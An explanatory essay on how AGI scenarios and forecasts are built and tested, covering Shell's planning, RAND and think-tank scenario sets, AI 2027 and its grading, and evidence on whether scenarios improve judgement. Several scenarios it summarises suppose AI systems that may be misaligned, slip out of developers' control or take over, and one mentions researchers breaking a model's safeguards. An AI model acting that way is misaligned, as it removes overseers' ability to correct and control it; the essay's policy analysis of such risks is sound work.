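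The French planners began by asking whether the government would open up its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce. Two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. Each pointed to an obvious strategy, but the strategies contradicted one another, so nobody could use the scenarios to make a decision. Shell's top managers later received a similar set for the world oil market and had the same trouble. Wack called these *first-generation scenarios*. Telling a manager that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel, for example, only quantifies an uncertainty he already recognizes.

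The planners had to separate what was uncertain from what was *predetermined*, meaning the consequences still to come from things that have already happened. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone who knows about it can predict that high water will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares some days later. To find what was predetermined about oil, Wack's team asked how much oil each producing country had and how much income it could usefully spend. No country had both plenty of oil and plenty of use for the income. Saudi Arabia, with its huge reserves, would earn more than it could use, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to pump as much as importers wanted. The planners concluded that a sharp rise in prices was certain and that only its timing and size were still open.

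In September 1972 Shell's planners showed the company's top managers this disruption alongside a second family of scenarios in which energy supplies held up. One of these needed three miracles: companies had to make large discoveries in every oil region at once, producers had to be happy to run down their reserves while inflation eroded the proceeds, and there could be no wars or accidents. Any such disruption would cause a shortage because nobody would have spare capacity to replace the lost supply. Managers who wanted to carry on as before could now see what they would have to believe. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the warning.

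Wack concluded that he should have been trying to change managers' *mental models*, the pictures of how the world works that they build from experience and use to make decisions. Even a well-made report has no effect if it leaves those models unchanged. In 1973 the team wrote for particular managers. It told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners that they were about to become a low-growth industry. The oil embargo that October persuaded anyone who still had doubts.

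Wack was describing his own success, and managers were persuaded partly by the embargo itself. Shell's style of scenario planning is famous because its planners foresaw a disruption, and they got managers to listen by arguing that it was close to certain. The method itself may still never really have been about predicting the future, as Harvard Business Review (2013) says.

### What writers of AI scenarios want

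Most people who write scenarios about AGI describe their purpose much as Wack did. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wanted to stimulate policymakers' thinking about AGI and the world order. They chose futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, because even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a response. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Their eight scenarios differ in whether one actor or many develop AGI and in who gains from it.

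| Outcome | Many developers | One dominant developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

A grid like this could easily have failed as Shell's French experiment did. Pavel and colleagues tried to avoid that by using *assumption-based planning*, an older RAND technique. Planners list what would have to be true for a given future to come about, then look for signposts, early signs that one of those assumptions is failing. The researchers revised their drafts after 26 interviews, mostly with AI experts, and they acknowledge that the scenarios may emphasize technical matters at the expense of other influences.

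In March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa, including intelligence officials and people from AI companies. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe the five futures the group discussed, from a stall in AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody can control. They ask readers to set aside for a while how likely these futures are and consider, "What if they occurred?" They thought a stall unlikely but kept it to mark one end of the range.

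Workshop participants sometimes write the scenarios. In one exercise, each person gets 75 minutes to write a best guess at how AGI arrives and what follows, with a warning that any forecast this specific will be inaccurate. The organisers use the exercise because concrete stories start interesting disagreements.

### Combining uncertainties into a set

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has published an unusually full account of how it builds a set of contrasting futures. Its researchers started in August 2024 with 25 developments that could change an important decision about AI. They dropped those that matter mainly because they cause others, such as a public backlash, which would make a treaty more likely. They also dropped those that mainly result from others, such as job losses. They defined the remaining nine precisely enough that each would be either true or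 false. Automated AI research, for instance, counts as true once AI agents can speed up the whole research process at least threefold.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible combinations of answers. The researchers cut these down by ruling out pairs and triplets of answers. For example, they thought the United States and China would not start an AI arms race unless AI could automate AI research, because otherwise neither government would treat the technology as a matter of national security. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, and one triplet removes an eighth. The four exclusions that the centre describes would together leave 210 combinations.

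The researchers then narrowed these to about ten, mostly by judgement. They grouped similar futures and merged two versions when changing one more answer would not alter the decisions facing a policymaker. Some of the earlier cuts were also choices about what to emphasise. The centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, do no large-scale harm. It considered such futures plausible but thought misuse more relevant to policy. A reader who counts the endings could therefore conclude, wrongly, that powerful open models nearly always lead to disaster.

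The team then wrote each future year by year, sent the drafts to 20 outside experts, none of them from industry, and revised the stories in response to their comments. The first draft of the arms race ended in acute conflict, but some reviewers thought the two countries might settle into a long rivalry, so the published version has both endings. The Centre for Future Generations published five scenarios with two endings each. They range from *Plateau*, in which AI hits technical limits, to *Take-off*, in which AI research speeds itself up, with *Big AI*, *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race* in between.

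*Plateau* has two endings, which depend on whether one training run succeeds. Progress slows in late 2026, and the leading company bets on a training run five times larger than that of any public model. In one ending, the result disappoints and investors pull out, but cheap AI keeps spreading and most people have time to adapt. In the other, the run succeeds, and a competitor called OmniAI soon releases a similar model for anyone to download. Within months, a group of researchers breaks the model's safeguards, and automated attacks overwhelm shops, delivery networks and town governments.

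The Centre for Future Generations gave its scenarios no probabilities because it wanted readers to take each one seriously. It did include quantified projections, in which the computing power used for the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in *Plateau* and 3.5-fold in *Take-off*, then grows more slowly in both. In its conclusions, the centre urges governments to pair scenarios with such projections too.

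Scenario sets like this need regular revision. Before the centre had finished, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released competitive open-weight models, so it updated the ending of *Take-off* so that AI development is spread across more countries. Britain's Government Office for Science released an updated set of its own, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026, with five futures built from six uncertainties. All five leave out British government policy, so that officials can add a policy and ask what it would change.

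### One detailed best guess

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, took the opposite approach. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows one course of events month by month. The group described the period up to mid-2025, asked what would follow, and repeated this until it reached an ending. It then discarded the draft and started again. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 readers. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more enjoyable.

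Most of the story depends on one quantity, the *AI R&D progress multiplier*. A multiplier of 1.5 means a company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI's help. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, reaches 1.5 in early 2026 with a system called Agent-1. Its successor, Agent-2, can triple the pace by January 2027. Each system helps build the next, so the multiplier keeps climbing. The writers do not assume this can go on forever. They point out that if ordinary research would reach its limits in five to ten years, research at a hundred times the speed would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

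The higher multiplier also gives other people in the story a reason to act. Once Agent-1 makes research 50% faster, a country that steals it gains the same advantage, so Chinese intelligence plans a theft. The spies will probably get only one chance, so their leaders have to decide whether to take Agent-1 now or wait for something better, a choice that would not have come up in a list of trends.

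The stated goal of *AI 2027* is predictive accuracy, so it is closer to a forecast than the other scenarios here, and readers can check it against events. The year in the title is the single year the writers considered most likely for AGI, but each of them put the midpoint of their estimates somewhat later. They also thought progress during that year could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in the story. They first wrote the ending in which OpenBrain races on, and later added one in which it slows down because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

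### A path the writers recommend

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what its writers think governments should do. By their account, their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, leads either to extinction or to an irreversible concentration of power, and they wanted to offer something better. They do not expect governments to adopt the plan, but they present what happens after its adoption as a prediction, so a critic who thinks the plan is politically hopeless can still argue about whether it would work.

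In the story, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. Without that agreement, AI Futures Project writes in its announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030. With it, the date moves to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, explain the four principles behind the deal:

- **Buying time.** Governments prohibit the rapid intelligence explosion that automated AI research could set off, so that progress stays closer to its historical pace.
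- **Total research transparency.** Companies publish what happens in the data centres where they train frontier models, including training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
- **Broad diffusion.** Several companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead.
- **Reversibility.** If the deal collapses, the computing capacity that countries have added since signing it gets destroyed, for example with kill switches that a rival controls.

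The principles depend on one another. Publishing research helps weaker companies catch up and makes cheating easier to spot, and the threat of destruction means that a country gains little by walking out. Each country would supervise its own companies and the others would check, with no world regulator. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the computing that matters for AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the first round of monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Those figures are reassuring only as long as dangerous systems need large data centres. If someone found a far more efficient way to train them, inspectors might miss the sites where it was happening.

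*Total research transparency would be nice* is sympathetic to the story and values how it shows demand for a deal building up. In the story, after more shocks like Claude Mythos Preview and growing anxiety about jobs, governments rush through a crude stopgap and improve it later. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* calls the plan the best blueprint anyone has published, but identifies people's conduct as its weakest link because it is harder to inspect than a data centre.

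Writing the story also changed the plan. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best programmers. Then they noticed that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They went back and added a crash programme to develop it, and moved that programme up their list of current priorities.

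### Branching choices and panels of experts

Planners can map the possible choices without recommending one path. *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018), by the Czech AI company GoodAI, does this from the viewpoint of an imaginary company, C1. It presents the decisions as a branching diagram, with outcomes coloured green, orange or red, and includes extreme cases to provoke discussion.

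In one branch, C1 builds AGI while its competitors are still racing, panics, deploys the system before testing it properly and loses control. If the AGI then improves itself faster than its developers can keep up, humans no longer control the future. If it improves more slowly, it disrupts the economy so badly that the affected groups form a safety consortium with C1 and bring the AGI back under control. In another branch, developers take safety seriously from the start, and some of them begin to cooperate on low-stakes problems. As trust grows, they come to build AGI together in an organisation modelled on the United Nations. Both branches can end with a powerful and safe AGI, but the first does so only after a near-disaster.

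GoodAI compared the branches of the diagram and concluded that cooperation between developers is among the most important ways to avoid the worst outcomes. The diagram doesn't show how to achieve that cooperation, and GoodAI called finding the right incentives for it one of the biggest challenges. The diagram also has no dates or probabilities, so a planner can use it to find the decisions that matter but not to judge how soon they will come up.

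Other scenario writers begin with expert opinion. In the *Delphi method*, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, so that the most outspoken expert has less influence. The Centre for Future Generations used parts of this method in its review, though some experts who had agreed to take part did not have time to finish. The Millennium Project, an international network of futurists that has long used expert surveys, published *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios* in 2026. *Navigating the AGI transition and the rise of the Synthetic Society* (Di Berardo, 2026) reports that the Millennium Project's director, Jerome Glenn, wants governments and civil society to hold foresight exercises on where AI may be in one, five and ten years. Asking many experts guards against one writer's fixed ideas, but the results can still reflect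 blind spots that the whole profession shares.

### Running a liability law through *AI 2027*

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, explains how anyone can use a finished scenario to test a policy. The person proposing the policy writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better. While writing, they keep asking what happens next and whether everyone in the story is acting in their own interest. Scenario scrutiny is meant to find weak points in a single plan, whereas scenario planning is used to explore many possible futures.

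Some proposals fail quickly when written out as a scenario. Retraining programmes, which have helped workers through earlier waves of automation, fail in a story where AI does all office work. The former office workers move into manual jobs, and AI researchers then start work on robots that can do those too. A plan to beat China to AGI is similarly incomplete. The essayist Gwern, whom the post quotes, asks what the United States would do with a year's lead before China caught up.

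The group's main example for AI safety is liability. Suppose that in 2026 Congress makes frontier developers *strictly liable*, meaning they must pay for harm their systems cause even if they were not careless. The law could do some good early in *AI 2027*, when OpenBrain releases Agent-1, a model that could help terrorists design biological weapons. If OpenBrain expected claims from victims, it would have a reason to test the model for longer or hold back some of its abilities.

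By the decisive months of 2027, OpenBrain is using a newer system, Agent-4, internally, and its AI research moves fifty times faster than it would without AI. The company can't tell whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give DeepCent the lead.

The law has little effect on that choice. Agent-4 has not yet injured anyone, so nobody has grounds to sue. The threat of later claims is also weak, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and if AI takes over there will be no court to award damages. Congress has no authority over DeepCent in any case. The AI Futures Project concludes that liability does not address the important part of the problem.

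A legislator could use this result to write a better law, one that covers systems a company uses only internally and requires developers to carry insurance. An insurer would then want to inspect Agent-4 before anything went wrong. Neither change would deal with DeepCent, because in the scenario that would require some kind of agreement with China, which a liability law cannot provide.

Supporters of liability can reasonably reply that *AI 2027* may be the wrong test. If criminals are the main danger, courts will still function after an attack, so the violent ending of *Plateau* is a fairer test of their view. OmniAI already hesitates before it releases its model. Under strict liability, its directors would also have to consider lawsuits from every business and town that hackers might attack with it. That might prevent the disaster in *Plateau*, even though the same law makes little difference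 in *AI 2027*.

The AI Futures Project accepts this reply and agrees that a modest policy need not solve the whole problem. It suggests that supporters of such a policy find a scenario in which it does matter, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much they had to distort the story to reach it. Passing the test doesn't make a policy good, but people can reasonably refuse to consider a policy that comes without a scenario. One reader objected in a comment on the post that the test assumes politicians are too rational, since some leaders act on ego or whim. A careful writer can allow for that, but only by guessing at leaders' personalities.

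### One story or many

The two approaches rest on different views of what makes people think well. In *Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario he co-wrote, Larsen (2026) argues that most plans for advanced AI stay abstract to fit many possible futures. Their contradictions stay hidden, he says, because nobody has worked the plans through in even one future. On this view, a single story is more useful than a survey of possibilities because the writer has to decide who does what and when.

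The opposing view is that a single scenario has too much influence on people's judgement. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) says that planners who work from only one scenario are more prone to *anchoring*, or sticking too closely to a first estimate. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, by a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues that neither forecasting nor expertise in AI yields reliable predictions, so strategists should judge each option against several plausible futures.

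Detail makes the problem worse. If a story has ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Each added step makes the story less likely to come true but easier to picture, and readers tend to judge events they can easily picture as more probable. The AI Futures Project warns its readers about this and says that good policies should also work in many other plausible worlds.

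Shell's experience gives each side partial support. In 1971 its managers learned little from a spread of futures, because the planners had varied only the obvious uncertainties. Wack later thought the six scenarios of 1972 were far too many. By 1973 his team was pressing one main story, the coming disruption. They also kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. This approach suited Shell because the planners had good grounds for thinking the disruption was certain. Writers of AGI scenarios rarely have such grounds, so a wider spread is safer for them. A single detailed story is still better for finding out whether a particular plan contradicts itself.

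Larsen would like a large set of competing scenarios, each as detailed as *Plan A*. But the AI Futures Project spent most of a year on that one scenario. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a reader predicts that many people who ought to read the scenario will not, because it is so long. If so, ministers are unlikely to read and compare ten scenarios of that length.

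## Whether scenarios improve judgement

Ministers who read a long scenario may not make better decisions. Companies adopted scenario planning well before anyone tested it. By 1981, 38% of the largest American companies (the Fortune 1000) reported using it. In 2014, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues could find only three experiments on whether it changes how managers think, all of them on students (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

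### Experiments on students and freight experts

Two of the three experiments measured confidence, with opposite results. In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins and put a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after working with scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. Schoemaker had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question again. *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) describes an experiment that included a control group. Its 186 participants read one scenario, two or none, then forecast a quantity such as world population over the next fifty years. Those who had read any scenario were more confident than those who had read none, even if they had read two that contradicted each other.

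The two results may not conflict. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek also asked how confident people felt, as a separate measure. Someone can feel surer that they understand a question and still allow for more possible answers.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports the third experiment, which tested 252 graduate management students for *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are presented as a gain or as a loss. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves, so this result may only show that they were happier with their choices.

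Phadnis and colleagues tested people who make long-range decisions for a living. They ran one-day workshops at three American transport agencies that were considering investments in roads, rail lines and ports for the next thirty years. Before the workshop, each invited expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how certain they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners in each group. Each group studied its scenario in the morning and answered the same questions again. In the afternoon, everyone saw all the scenarios and answered a third time.

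Experts at a state transport department changed 55% of their judgements between the first and last questionnaires, and those at a seaport changed almost 70%. Yet overall confidence hardly changed. At the port, it averaged 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after, because some experts became surer and others less sure.

People's opinions tended to follow the scenario they had studied. When experts at the port changed their minds about a project that their group considered useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured the project, compared with 47% across all projects. The same experts cast the group votes, so part of this pattern is people being consistent. Those who had been completely certain beforehand changed 37% of their judgements after studying one scenario, compared with 71% for the whole group. If this holds for AGI, scenarios will have the least effect on committed believers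 and sceptics.

The most useful result came from the third agency, where 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, and the share for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. But they could see from the questionnaire which options were more flexible, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. There was again no control group, because the agencies were using the workshops for real planning.

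None of this shows that the decisions turned out better. An older field study linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that strong companies may be more likely to use it. A later laboratory study, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, comes closer to measuring results. Its participants played a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them do so by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though how much it helped depended on their earlier performance.

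*Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Schoemaker and Phadnis, still calls scenario planning critical for strategists in uncertain times. The experiments support the more modest claim that several contrasting scenarios can make people more willing to change course or keep their options open. The freight experts used their scenarios only once and did not have to answer for the outcome, unlike the managers at Shell.

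### Why a detailed future seems likely

Readers overrate detailed stories partly because of the *conjunction fallacy*, the tendency to judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1983. In one of their tests, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations is at least as likely as a break together with an invasion. The invasion gives people a reason for the break, and they judge the story by how well its parts fit together.

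A scenario can alert readers to a risk they had missed, but it can also make them overestimate the sequence of events it describes. Suppose the chance of a major AI cyberattack next year is 20%, and the chance that the government takes over an AI company is 30% if the attack happens and 5% if it doesn't. The probability of an attack followed by a takeover is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. The probability of a takeover for any reason is 0.06 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. A reader who has never thought about cyberattacks might put a takeover at 5%. After reading a vivid scenario in which an attack leads to a takeover, she might give that sequence 15%. She would have been right to raise her estimate of a takeover to 10%, because she had overlooked cyberattacks as a cause. But 15% is too high for the sequence, which can't be more likely than a takeover for any reason.

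That missed route is an example of an *unpacking effect*. People give an event a higher probability when someone splits it into named parts, because each part brings its own examples to mind. This can correct an estimate that was too low, but it can also produce impossible totals. A reader who considers ten possible futures one at a time might give each a reasonable-looking 15%, for a total of 150%. Asking for all ten probabilities together, with a line for "none of these", makes the error easy to see.

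The freight experts' opinions followed the scenario they had spent the morning on, perhaps because they anchored on the future they could picture best. The distortion can also begin before the scenarios are written. The consultancy McKinsey warns in *Overcoming obstacles to effective scenario planning* that planners tend to rely on what they already know when gathering material.

A writer can't solve these problems by choosing the most likely event at every step. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains why in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, it most likely won't happen in any given month. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. A story built only from the most likely months is therefore too uneventful. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few strange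 events, although each one he added would have given critics something improbable to point at. *AI 2027* did commit to a particular set of goals for its misaligned AI, to which he recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

### When a scenario becomes an argument

People who present scenarios often want something from their audience. *The Role of Scenario Presentation in the Selection of Innovation Projects* (Avagyan, Camacho and colleagues, 2019) studied teams that pitch new projects by showing a best and a worst case for future cash flow. When the two cases were close together, decision-makers trusted the team's expertise more and were more likely to choose an ambitious project over a safe one. A team can therefore gain by showing less uncertainty than it has, and so can anyone who writes a scenario to promote a policy.

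Labels that state a scenario's purpose help readers allow for this. AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040: Plan A* as "a recommendation, not a prediction". *AI 2027* is harder to classify. It aimed for accuracy and disclaimed any recommendation, but Lifland says the team also chose to write a story because readers find one more pressing than an abstract argument.

A scenario can also help to bring about the events it describes. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal an American model and the Chinese government merges its AI companies. An American official who believes this may push for more secrecy and speed, and Chinese officials who notice may then start a programme they had not planned. Alternatively, a government could read the warning and tighten security so that the theft fails, which would make the scenario look wrong because its warning had worked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting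 and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), RAND's review of the field, lists this problem, known as *reflexivity*, among the limits of current methods. The AI Futures Project now avoids part of it by forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

Few scenarios make claims that anyone can mark right or wrong. *AI 2027* gives dates for its predictions and often numbers, such as a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington in late 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) assesses the first year. For each number it estimates a *pace*, where 1 means that events are on schedule and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. The scenario has a leading AI company reaching a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication.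 OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, a pace of roughly a third.

Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged by category so that computing power, which was mostly on schedule and accounted for seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. A simple average of all 15 came to 75%. The prediction about the length of coding tasks that AI can complete had two scores because the original graph contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on the published curve and 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

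By mid-2026, AI Futures Project had raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. In October, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts and judged *AI 2027* one of the most accurate. Most forecasters had underestimated AI progress. For example, superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

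| Claim in *AI 2027* | Expected date | What happened | Scored by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | Mid-2025 | 74.5% | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | End of 2025 | About $20 billion | AI Futures Project |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0–2 months among American companies | AI Futures Project |
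| The largest AI company has annualised revenue of $38 billion | September 2026 | About $65 billion | Todd |
| China's best models are six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months | AI Futures Project |
| China starts merging its AI companies | Mid-2026 | Its main developers still compete | Nardo |

The last row is the most important for transition planning. In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo argued that people known for forecasting AI well earned that reputation on technical questions, which they could answer by extending trends. Political and cultural predictions have done much worse. For example, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate ideological networks and that AI would shift people's political views. The AI Futures Project's biggest error in *AI 2027* was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind.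 The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no progress, though the project wonders whether another measure would have been fairer.

A high score for *AI 2027* is therefore good evidence about the speed of the technology but weak evidence about the government actions in the scenario. The hardest predictions also concern events still to come. *AI 2027* said when it was published that its predictions up to the end of 2026 were much better grounded than the later ones, which depend on AI speeding up its own development.

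### A curve that reaches infinity

Kokotajlo's estimates have moved in both directions. His median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, and it later slipped to about 2030. In 2026 he and his colleagues began moving their dates earlier again. They track a milestone called the *automated coder*, an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's next update moved the dates slightly earlier still.

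*AI 2027* has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. At the February grading's pace of 0.65 times the scenario's, those intervals become 32 and 49 months, so the same change would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the change to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

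The original forecast relied on a mathematical model that drew heavy criticism. In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the model's code and assumptions in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). Titotal mainly criticised the curve for AI's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. On an ordinary exponential curve, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The model gave substantial weight to a *superexponential* curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

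Suppose the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total is then 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + …, which never exceeds 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 50 months, however many doublings there are. The horizon becomes infinite in a little over four years, whether it started at one minute or one hour. A forecast from such a curve depends far more on the assumed shape than on what AI can do today, so the shape needs a good justification, and titotal did not think it had one. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends using imperfect models, largely agrees on this point. Its writer had already found the assumption of superexponential growth suspicious and tried running the code with the probability of such growth set close to zero.

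Lifland, who had built the model, accepted some of the objections and revised it. titotal thought that most of them still applied to the new version. The two also disagreed about whether anyone should publish such a model. titotal had seen people make life decisions based on it, and wanted either a sound theory or a proper test against data first. Lifland replied that publishing a flawed model lets others see where an estimate comes from and correct it. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model should match past data, and finds titotal too strict in places.

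titotal was right that the curve gave little support to any particular year. But an outsider could only show this because Lifland had published the code, which is a real advantage over a forecaster's private hunch. By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project itself wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including strong disagreement about how superexponential the trend should be.

The group now gives most weight to *coding uplift*, or how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. The simplest forecast based on it assumes that the gain, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that the gain doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months. Counting from the middle of 2026, the forecast date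 is spring 2028.

This trend is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, but nobody has measured today's uplift well. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4 in an April survey, whereas a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low. Starting from 1.2 would add about a year. Kokotajlo is somewhat reassured that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all lead to similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously leaned towards the answer they expected.

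### Who read it and what they did

*AI 2027* drew far more attention than its writers expected. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, recommended it as a way to notice important questions rather than as a sure prediction. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in a May 2025 interview with *The New York Times* that he had read it. Most of this attention came before any of the scenario's predictions could be checked, so it owed little to their accuracy.

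Lifland told AXRP that the title of AI 2027 made people focus on that year more than the group had anticipated, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 was not the writers' median forecast. The group eventually added a note to the front page to prevent misunderstandings. Lifland still thinks many people moved in the right direction, towards taking the early arrival of AGI seriously. He also thinks people who now enter AI safety because of the scenario probably understand the danger more clearly than those who enter for other reasons.

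The writers also hoped to start a debate between competing scenarios, and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives. Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped, and wished that more people had built on the work. One reader did create the *AI 2027 tracker*, an independent website that gives each prediction its own page, with evidence on both sides and what would change the verdict. The site tells planners what to watch for, which is close to what they want from a scenario.

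Some of the best evidence that the exercise improved anyone's thinking comes from the writers. For their hopeful ending, they spent a while looking for a version in which humanity survives even if alignment takes much longer than a few months to solve, but they could not make the necessary international politics believable. In the published ending, the leading company slows down for only a few months, and its new methods happen to work. From the failed drafts, they learned how much their good outcome depended on luck. Readers who see only the finished story miss most of that lesson, which is a reason for officials to write scenarios as well as read them.

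### What forecasts do better, and what scenarios do better

Forecasts are especially useful because people can learn from their errors. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI's analysis with the AI Futures Project, covers a survey that asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025. Everyone could see the results within a year. Some forecasts fail badly. In December 2024, according to Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. That result would not have contradicted a vague story about AI transforming science, so people would have learned nothing from comparing the two.

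Forecasts of AGI don't yet have this advantage. Sarma and colleagues point out that no such forecast has come due, so nobody knows which forecasters to trust. The forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is framed. In the large survey of AI researchers that they cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of work. Even for a single definition, framing the question differently can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues do see predictive value in some of the inputs, such as trends in computing power and how much money investors are willing to risk.

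Sarma and colleagues also observe that officials have tended to ignore forecasts, partly because they can't learn from a probability what their own decision would change. Suppose forecasters put the chance that a foreign government steals a leading AI model next year at 20%. A minister can't do much with that number alone. If the forecasters also estimate that a new security law would lower the chance to 8%, she can weigh a reduction of 12 percentage points against the law's downsides. Sarma and colleagues want more of these conditional forecasts.

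Scenarios are more useful for identifying questions to plan around. Military planners prepare for an attack on Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible, would have enormous consequences and takes years to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way and using forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for and when to revise them. One trigger they suggest is AI automating more than half of AI research. If that happened, officials would have to rethink any plan that assumes they have decades to adjust.

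## Exercises that rehearse the arrival of AGI

Military planners who prepare for an attack also rehearse it, often around a table without troops. In a *tabletop exercise*, each player takes a role, such as a minister or a company director. The organiser describes an opening situation, and the players discuss it and decide what to do. At a set time, the organiser gives them new information, which often makes their first decision look worse, and they decide again. Afterwards, the players review their choices, and the organiser writes up the lessons in an *after-action report*.

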